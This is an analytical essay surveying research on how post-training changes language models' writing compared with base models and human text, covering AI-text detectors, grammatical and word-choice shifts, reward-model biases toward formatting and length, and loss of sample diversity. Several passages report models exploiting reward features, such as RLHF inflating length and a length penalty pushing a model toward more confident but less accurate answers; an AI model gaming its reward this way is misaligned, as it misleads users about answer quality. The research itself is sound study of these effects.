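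A classifier accuracy of 75 to 85% means that the total variation distance (TV) between the base models' replies and the human ones is at least 0.5 to 0.7. That is a large distance for single sentences. The classifier was trained on the models' own replies, so a lack of training examples can't have hidden the difference.

Part of that distance may come from the study's design rather than from how the models write. Pagan and colleagues drew the human replies at random instead of matching them to the messages the models answered, so the classifier could have used differences in topic. The models also had to write one sentence, while people could write as much as they liked, and word count was among the more useful features for a second classifier on Bluesky and Reddit. Both problems affect base and tuned models alike, so they inflate the distance from human text more than they explain why base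 models were harder to detect.

Sampling at $T = 0.8$ also adds some distance from human text. In the pet example, a base model that had learned the human answers perfectly would say "dog" 65.5% of the time instead of 60%. Over 30 such independent choices, the best possible classifier could tell the model from people about 64% of the time. The study therefore gives no firm figure for how far a base model's distribution, sampled at $T = 1$, is from human text.

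Replies that were harder to detect still differed from human replies in some respects. Pagan and colleagues compared the replies across 194 categories of topic and emotion. Under persona prompts, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the models that differed from people in the most categories, although their replies were relatively hard for the BERT classifier to detect. The changes that lowered detection also moved the replies further in meaning from what the users had written. On Bluesky, for example, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, where 1 is the maximum. Apparently, a base model can roughly match a platform's style while saying different things from its users.

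### Other classifiers and other base models

Classifiers could recognise base-model text before chat assistants existed. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) recounts that Solaiman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on GPT-2 output in 2019. The classifier distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with high accuracy when the test data resembled its training data. GPT-2 had no post-training, so chatbot habits can't explain the result. Text sampled at full temperature would have given a classifier many clues, since Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large became incoherent at that setting.

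GPT-2 is much weaker than the models in the recent comparisons, which may no longer make the same errors. But the finding extends to some larger models. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) trained classifiers on one model family at a time. For Meta's OPT models and the research group EleutherAI's models, both mainly base models, these classifiers did better than ones trained on a mixture of families. Text from such models seems to have distinctive features that a detector built for chatbots could easily miss.

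Detection methods that learn from no labelled examples avoid the problem of missing training data. One such method, Fast-DetectGPT, was tested in Xu and Zubiaga's study, where it distinguished the original Llama-7B's text from human text much better on StackExchange questions than on general instructions. How human a base model's text looks evidently depends heavily on what the model is writing.

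No one seems to have run a matched test on long prose from current base models yet. It would involve taking the essays and news stories for which Pangram labeled base-model text as human, training one classifier on the base versions and another on the tuned versions, and comparing their errors.

### How clean is a base model?

Recent base models have also learned from machine-written text. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, suggest that generative AI now writes just over half of new web articles. Pretraining corpora also contain decades of older text, but the share of machine text will rise unless developers filter it out. Pangram keeps machine text out of its human examples by using only text from 2021 and earlier.

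Some developers also add assistant-style data on purpose, as the Allen Institute did in the midtraining of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is unusual mainly in how fully its developers document it. Its base version is a good baseline for measuring what post-training adds, but a poor example of a model trained only on human writing.

Contamination of this kind makes the effect of assistant training look smaller than it is, because the base model has already moved part of the way. It also adds to the base model's distance from human text, though by a limited amount. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a base model's texts follow a chatbot's distribution $c$ and the rest follow the human distribution exactly. Then

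$$\mathrm{TV}(h, m) = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{TV}(h, c) \le \varepsilon$$

We can roughly estimate $\varepsilon$ from Pangram's results. In the comparison by Anand and colleagues, Pangram flagged nearly all of the tuned text but only 9.2% of the base text. If it detects chatbot-like text from a base model as reliably as text from a real chatbot, at most about 9% of those base texts were chatbot-like. Other prompts could produce more chatbot-like text, since the ones used here began with human writing and the researchers screened the base outputs for quality.

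Newer base models have not clearly become less human in style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as the last model not trained on synthetic text from earlier language models. It did very well on the benchmark, but Llama 3.1, a later base model, did best overall. Llama 3.1's style was closer to human writing than that of the tuned models in the comparison, even if its training data included machine text.

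### How much of the detector gap survives

The objection does not affect the measured distance between base and tuned models. Pangram's flagging rates imply a distance of at least about 0.89, whatever examples Pangram was trained on. Post-training therefore changed the text by at least that much in these comparisons, even if every "human" verdict on base-model text was wrong.

Commercial detectors' verdicts are weak evidence that base-model text is close to human text. Pangram gave the Llama base model's text an average human score of nearly 99%, but a BERT classifier catches base models' one-sentence replies most of the time. The two detectors were tested on different genres and have to meet different standards. A classifier with 80% accuracy may wrongly flag one person in five, which no school could accept. Because a commercial detector has to avoid such errors, it can pass text that is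 clearly different from human writing.

Pagan and colleagues' results support the claim that base models are closer to people than tuned models are, but the difference is smaller than the commercial scores suggest. With persona prompts, detection accuracy was between 85 and 100% for every model, so no two models could differ by more than 15 points. That corresponds to a difference of at most 0.30 in the minimum distance from human text, and the gap shrank further with better prompts and fine-tuning.

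Longer texts would not necessarily show a larger gap between base and tuned models. Small differences from human writing add up over a long passage, so a classifier could distinguish both from human text with nearly 100% accuracy, even if one differed much more per sentence. A better measure would be how much text the classifier needs to reach a given accuracy. If base text is closer to human text than tuned text is, the classifier should need more of it.

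## What changes in the wording and grammar of tuned models?

Detector scores show that post-training changes a model's writing, but not which features change. Linguists have looked for those features by counting constructions and words. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in February 2025) compared six models with human authors. The tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when given a podcast transcript or a film script to imitate, while the base models wrote more like humans.

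### Grammar in Llama 3 and GPT-4o

Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts. The texts came from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They asked each model to continue the first passage for another 500 words in the same style, then compared its continuation with the second passage of the human text.

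Four of the six models were the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, tuned OpenAI models whose base versions are not public. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with continuations from all six.

The researchers then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber used to tell kinds of speech and writing apart. The table gives GPT-4o's rates for five of them, with invented examples.

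| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Wiping his glasses, the clerk read the form again." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That the shop had closed surprised nobody." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "The cancellation caused disappointment." | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "a warm and quiet kitchen" | 1.9 times |
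| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken." | About half |

The instruct versions of Llama 3 also strongly favoured the first four. All the tuned models used participial clauses two to five times as often as human writers, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models were closer to human rates for participial clauses, nominalisations and passives. The 70-billion-parameter models mostly showed the same patterns as the 8-billion ones.

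Participial clauses and nominalisations both fit more information into a sentence. "The cancellation caused disappointment" expresses two events as nouns, where a speaker might say "they cancelled it and we were sad". GPT-4o's style only partly resembles academic writing. Both use many nominalisations, but academic writers also use many passives, which GPT-4o tends to avoid.

Some differences depend on the model family rather than on tuning. All the Llama 3 models, including the base versions, joined whole clauses ("The bus was late, and we missed the film") more often than people did, while the GPT-4o models did so less often. The Llama 3 models used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often than people did, and the GPT-4o models used them more often.

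Reinhart and colleagues attribute the shift to instruction tuning. But the Llama 3 instruct models they compared with the base models had also been through preference optimisation, so the comparison supports only the broader claim that post-training as a whole caused the shift. Meta has not published enough detail about the tuning to work out which stage was responsible.

### Telling people and models apart by grammar

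Reinhart and colleagues also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the source of a passage from its rates of the 66 features. It chose among seven sources (people and the six models) and was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes confused the larger and smaller versions of the same model. It labelled only 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-written.

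The two base models wrote a third of the machine passages, so even if every machine passage that the classifier mistook for human was theirs, it missed only 12.6% of base-model text. It therefore flagged at least 87% of base-model passages and about 10% of human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text is at least about 0.78. This is close to the matched test on long prose needed to follow up the commercial detectors' results, although it uses hand-picked features and only one family of base models. Over 500 words, base-model text is evidently not close to human text, even if it uses individual features at close to human rates.

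Reinhart and colleagues trained separate classifiers to distinguish each model's text from human text. Random forests typically reached 93 to 98% accuracy. Logistic regression, which only adds up each feature's separate contribution, did about as well on the tuned models but reached only around 75% on the Llama base models. Much of the difference between the base models' text and human text therefore lies in combinations of features. For example, a base model may use slang and passives about as often as people do, but combine them in passages where a person wouldn't.

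The tuned models' writing patterns also appeared in text from a model outside the study. Random forests trained on tuned models' text did better than chance at recognising scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, while those trained on base models' text were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

### Two generations of models writing the news

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, examines whether models' grammar has become less varied over time. The older models were base models released by 2023: four sizes of LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The newer ones were tuned models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times articles, given the headline and the first three words. The researchers compared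 the older models' paragraphs with the newspaper's own from late 2023 and early 2024, and the newer models' paragraphs with the newspaper's from 2025.

They analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar that identifies the construction behind each phrase. It also assigns each word a lexical type, which describes how the word behaves in a sentence and is much finer than "noun" or "verb". "Said", for instance, can belong to a class of verbs that take a whole clause. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th type in a collection of texts, the two measures of diversity are

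$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Shannon index, $H$, is the entropy of the types, and the Simpson index, $D$, is the chance that two random draws are of different types. In the pet example, $H$ is 0.90 and $D$ is 0.54 for the human answers, compared with 0.26 and 0.12 for the tuned model's. Gude and colleagues computed both indices over whole collections, so their results describe the range of grammar a model uses, not how much its answers to one prompt vary.

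The newspaper's grammar barely changed between the two periods. The newspaper used a wider range of constructions than any model, and the newer models used a narrower range than the older ones. The older base models used a more diverse set of lexical types than the newspaper, but the newer models had lost much of that diversity. Part of this loss therefore brought the models closer to the newspaper, and only the part below the newspaper's level moved them away from human text.

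Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning narrows a model's range, but their comparison alone can't separate tuning from everything else that changed between generations, because every older model in the study is a base model and every newer one is tuned. Mistral 7B comes closest to a controlled comparison because it appears in both groups at the same size.

| Text | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
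|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.4 | 38% | 13% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, tuned | 25.9 | 4% | 2% |

The tuned Mistral writes almost no short sentences or fragments, which make up a large part of real news prose. But its prompt was also different. The base model just continued the text, while the tuned model was told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of, say, two or three sentences, with no title or bullet points. Those instructions alone could remove many fragments.

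Model size explains the difference poorly, since short sentences made up 35 to 39% of the output of all four older LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Reinhart and colleagues' results also count against the idea that models differ only because some are newer. Their Llama 3 base models are more recent than Gude and colleagues' older group, yet they stayed near human rates while the tuned versions moved away. Tuning is the more likely cause of the narrowing, although Reinhart and colleagues measured how often features occur, not how diverse they are. Running the base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B v0.3 on the 2025 headlines would test this directly.

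Post-training against false statements may also narrow the range. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models avoid names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quotes anyone, and they suspect this training is the reason. A reporter can quote what the mayor said, but a model given only a headline would have to invent the quotation, as base models often do. If this explanation is right, some of the lost diversity comes from making fewer things up, and a tuned model given the reporter's notes should recover part of it.

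### Where "delve" and "tapestry" come from

Tuned models also overuse particular words. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages, across all those genres. Base models overused words too, but in a different way. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it got stuck in a loop and repeated the name 308 times in one passage.

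Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, investigated where such habits in scientific English come from. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had spiked without an obvious reason (unlike "omicron") and that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when writing abstracts. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training sources than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian raters.

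That left post-training as a possible cause. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in the instruct model, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51. The size of the increase is uncertain for the rarest words, since 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's whole output. But the overall pattern is solid. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, it also used 813 significantly more than the human authors did.

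Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, but one abstract in each pair contained many more of the words that the instruct model favours. AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 90% of their participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

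Chance could explain this preference. Juzek and Ward ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the preference only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The significance level they report for the regression tests the preference against 0%, not 50%. A chi-square test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their 2024 rating study was also inconclusive. Participants in India showed no overall preference for the 21 words and disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

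Even a slight preference could have a large effect after training. In the usual kind of reward model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. RLHF trained to its optimum would multiply the favoured abstract's probability relative to the other's by $e^{0.096/\beta}$, which is 2.6 with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and about 120 with $\beta = 0.02$. The abstracts differed in many words, so each word would get only part of this boost.

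Juzek and Ward did not train a model, so the link between raters' preferences and "delve" is still an inference. The base and instruct models also differ in their supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward consider this an unlikely source of the words, but it is more likely than they suggest, because developers often fine-tune on responses written by other tuned models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. A model could pick up "tapestry" from those responses even if no rater had preferred it.

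### Headings, lists and bold text

Evidence about formatting comes from much larger collections of preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets in which people had chosen between responses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features. They then estimated how each feature relates to people's choices when length is held constant.

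On LMArena, a response with headings, lists and bold text had a predicted win rate 19 percentage points higher than one without them. The two responses differed in this way in 45% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on these votes would have many examples from which to learn this preference. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 percentage points, although an estimated 18% of the raters prefer paragraphs.

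Other preferences depend on who is judging. Reddit users favour slang and jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM, two datasets built for training or studying assistants, mark them down. So the assistant's manner doesn't follow from human preferences in general, and a developer who trained on Reddit votes might get a chattier model.

Movva and colleagues point out that these results are correlations. Voters may choose formatted responses because better models happen to use more formatting. But a reward model can learn the association whether or not formatting influenced the votes.

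Movva and colleagues ran one training experiment, on refusals. LMArena voters tend to reject responses that decline a request, even when the request is harmful. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changing the labels for one feature can therefore change what a reward model favours. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with formatting or use the reward model to train a chatbot.

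### Experiments on length

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues (2024) ran RLHF with a reward that depended only on the length of the response. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning. The usual reward model had apparently learned from its training data to score long answers higher, and much of what looked like better quality was extra length.

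Reinforcement learning can greatly lengthen responses even in a model that has already been through post-training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard algorithm doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified algorithm that rescales the reward to discourage padding left the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Longer answers are evidently a side effect of how the reward is set up.

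Not every reward model favours length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where each had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. An older type of model, based on DeBERTa, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One, from the Allen Institute, chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Reward models may treat chat answers differently, but a developer can't assume that two reward models have the same preference for length.

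Penalising length can also change other parts of a model's style. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. They trained the model four times at each of three settings, one of which had no penalty. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length and confidence tend to go together in the reward, so when training can no longer gain reward from one, it increases another.

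Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on participial clauses or nominalisations. Raters may like dense prose itself, or they may reward something that accompanies it, such as more information in an answer.

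## How much variety is lost across repeated samples?

Sample diversity is how much a model's outputs differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. If many people ask a model the same question, they might get many different answers, or one answer in slightly different words. Counts of words and grammatical constructions don't show which of these happens. When a tuned model has lower sample diversity than its base model, researchers call the drop diversity collapse, or mode collapse.

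### Early reports from GPT-3

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, reports a loss of variety in text-davinci-002, a tuned model from the GPT-3 series, compared with OpenAI's base model davinci. When Janus asked "are bugs real?" at full temperature, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied much more. When Janus rewrote the beginning of a reply and let text-davinci-002 continue, it usually still ended with almost the same sentence.

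Janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. People are also biased when they pick "random" numbers, so a model that imitates them should be too. Janus therefore tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still clearly favoured one number.

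Janus first blamed RLHF, then added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI said it had used the same human feedback data with a slightly different method. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, disputed the link to RLHF, and a reply pointed to the narrow range of poems that ChatGPT would write. Examples like these couldn't show how much variety models had lost or which training had removed it.

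### Ways to measure variety

Suppose a model answers the question "What pet should I get?" three times, with "Get a dog", "A dog would suit you" and "Get a tortoise".

The distinct n-gram score measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and the score is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number. The three answers contain eight two-word runs, six of them different, so the score is 0.75. Longer outputs repeat common phrases more, so researchers often adjust the score for length.

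Mean embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A neural network turns each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the two dog answers have a cosine of 0.9 and the tortoise answer has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them, the distances are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and their mean is 0.5.

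The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. If $K$ is the table of similarities between $n$ outputs, with ones on the diagonal, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, as probabilities do. If all the outputs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If they have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are equal and the score is $n$. The three pet answers score about 2.1.

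Entropy over categories is the Shannon index that Gude and colleagues used, applied to kinds of answer instead of grammatical types. Two thirds of the answers are "dog" and one third are "tortoise", so the entropy is 0.64. Raising $e$ to that power gives 1.9 effective categories.

These measures can give different results. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Vendi score for sets of 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 1.8 for its fully tuned versions, while distinct n-grams stayed level or rose. The tuned models were putting the same content into different words. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, since a model can spread probability over many possible words at every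 step and still always reach the same conclusion.

Variety for one prompt also differs from variety across prompts. Suppose a base model recommends a cat or a dog with equal probability, whether the owner lives in a flat or on a farm. Its tuned version always recommends a cat for the flat and a dog for the farm. Over both prompts together, each model recommends cats half the time, but the tuned model has no variety left for either prompt. For entropy over categories, the relationship is exact:

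$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

For a prompt $X$ and answer $Y$, the entropy across prompts, $H(Y)$, is the average entropy within a prompt, $H(Y \mid X)$, plus the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much the answer depends on the prompt. In the example, tuning lowers $H(Y \mid X)$ from 0.69 to zero and raises $I(X;Y)$ by the same amount. A model that followed its prompts more closely could therefore give less varied answers to each prompt without losing any variety across prompts.

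### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both within and across prompts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then applied RLHF using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The fine-tuned and RLHF versions each generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at full temperature. The researchers measured variety within a prompt by scoring the 16 summaries of each post as a set and averaging the scores across posts. They measured variety across prompts by taking one summary of each post and scoring the whole set.

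RLHF greatly reduced the variety of outputs for the same prompt, measured by both distinct n-grams and embedding distance. Variety across different prompts fell much less. The pattern was the same in five sizes of OPT, another model family. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful change.

The small loss across prompts suggests that the RLHF model's summaries had become a little more alike whatever the post was about. The reward model's scoring alone doesn't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary ones.

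Kirk and colleagues' comparison starts from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much variety that step removed or added. The model had learned from summaries written by people, so at least part of the later loss of variety was probably a move away from human variety. But they did not check how much people's summaries of the same post differ.

In early tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the supervised and RLHF models, possibly because their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its supervised version, reduced variety among responses to the same prompt instead of restoring it.

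### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. One is Meta's instruct model. The other three come from the Tülu 3 project and were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which also includes reinforcement learning.

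Each model produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base models' numbers weren't quite uniform, and 7 was already their most common answer. But the tuned models' numbers were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform on a chi-squared measure. Meta's instruct model answered 7 most of the time. Of the tuned models, the one with only SFT stayed closest to uniform.

West and Potts then asked for ten numbers at once. Across all the sequences, the numbers appeared more evenly, and three of the 70-billion-parameter tuned models came closer to uniform than the base model, partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one set in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

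Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. A player who chose at random would on average break even at rock paper scissors and be found in one of every seven rounds of hide and seek. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

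| Player | Rounds in which the seeker found it | Rock paper scissors, wins minus losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, in theory | 14.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 24.5% | −15.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 46.9% | −21.3 |
| Tülu, DPO | 65.1% | −34.0 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 66.8% | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.0% | −50.1 |

The seeker always looks in the model's most likely hiding place, so the first column is also roughly the average probability of that place. The instruct model put more than two thirds of its probability on one of the seven places.

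The correct answer in these tests is a uniform distribution, but West and Potts point out that people also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which is another common human habit. Post-training may therefore have moved some of these choices towards human behaviour, or past it, but the study has no human answers to the same prompts to show which. It does show that tuned models are worse at being unpredictable on request.

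In a task closer to ordinary use, three of the 70-billion-parameter models (the base, the instruct and the full Tülu) each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday subjects. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant, and it won on overall preference once. Across poems, overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems whether or not they were original.

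All five of the instruct model's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", while the base model's five each begin differently. With only four subjects and 15 poems on each, the contest results are suggestive at best. But the repeated opening shows the same kind of narrowing that Janus described three years earlier, this time in a newer model with a documented base version.

### Comparing models with groups of people

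To measure distance from human variety, researchers need repeated answers from people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used two existing collections. In one, people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words from a set of 88 colours, and later chose again. The repeat separates uncertainty from disagreement. If everyone had the same vague idea of the colour of "optimism", one person's two choices would differ about as much as the choices of two people. For each word, the score is

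$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{|\Delta_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of people, $\Delta_{\text{internal}}$ is the distance between one person's two choices and $\Delta_{\text{population}}$ is the distance between different people's choices. If a person's own choices are 10 units apart and choices by different people are 30 apart, that person contributes 14.1. The human average was 15.82, because people differed more from each other than from themselves.

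Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants with each model by varying the prompt, for example with a description of a person's age, job and home town, or by raising the temperature. No model reached the human score. The other collection contained judgments of which of two things was more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below these values, and they generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

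Simulated participants disagreed with each other on individual questions about as often as people do, or more often. But they rarely formed groups with consistent views, as people with different ideas of a politician would. Random variation can make a model's answers look diverse even when they don't resemble the answers of a population.

The study provides less evidence about post-training, because Murthy and colleagues had to drop the only true base model, Llama 2, after too many of its answers were invalid. The remaining comparison was between instruction-tuned models and versions that had also learned from preferences. Preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 on average and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079. The drop in colour score is only about 3% of the human score, so preference training apparently explains little of the gap between models and people on the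 colour task. Some of that gap may also come from the format, since people clicked on colours while the models had to write colour codes.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, counted how many different answers a user would see. They gave 20 tuned models 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, and drew ten answers per prompt from each model at full temperature. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. They used a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs to apply this test. Its results are fairly noisy, and the paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

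They also calculated a combined score for variety and quality, on a scale up to 10:

$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}] \cdot u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, as rated by a reward model, and $p = 0.8$ is the chance that a user asks for another answer. Repeated answers add nothing to the score, so a model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

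| Model | Different answers in ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Within a model family, larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most but had a low combined score, so many of its varied answers can't have been very good. All 20 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and none is a base model. The figures therefore measure how varied tuned models were at that time, not how much variety post-training removed.

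For a human comparison, eight of the authors answered 100 of the prompts. They named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. They also named seven different winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, while four of the five printed GPT-4o answers name Maryam Mirzakhani. On average, the authors' answers varied more than those of the three leading models in the comparison. The eight all worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

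Human answers vary, but they aren't random. When the eight authors each imagined rolling a 20-sided die, five reported 17 or higher, which would happen about 1% of the time with a fair die.

As Zhang and colleagues note, one person would probably recommend the same car every time, so GPT-4o's consistency is unusual only when compared with a population.

### Is lost variety a loss?

Some researchers think these measurements exaggerate the harm. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that tuned models combine in one answer the information that base models spread over many. Suppose people who cycle to work each give one reason for doing so, and cost, health and speed are equally common. A base model that imitates them perfectly also gives one reason per answer, so the entropy of its answers is 1.10 nats. A tuned model that always lists all three reasons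 has an entropy of zero, but each reader learns more from it.

The tuned model in this example is more useful than the base model but less like people. It lists all three reasons, which nobody in the example does, so the total variation distance (TV) between its answers and human answers is 1, the maximum. The argument applies only to answers that can be combined. A model can't combine several hiding places or die rolls into one, and a poem that combined five poems would probably be bad.

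Another objection is that much of a base model's variety consists of bad answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) adjusts diversity for quality. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the result as showing that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each make ten attempts at a program. Three of the base model's attempts work, each using a different method, while nine of the tuned model's attempts work, using four methods in total. The base model's attempts may be more varied overall, but the tuned model gives a programmer more working methods.

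The same example can support the opposite conclusion if we compare only working programs. Among three from each model, the base model's would all differ, while the tuned model's would often repeat a method. Which comparison matters depends on whether attempts or good answers are scarce. In Olmo 3, removing wrong answers explains only part of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the loss on one instruction-following test and 38% on one programming test.

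Filtering for quality removes some of the variety in human text, which includes mistakes, clumsy jokes and bad advice. Quality-adjusted diversity is therefore a poor measure of distance from human text, though it is a reasonable measure of usefulness.

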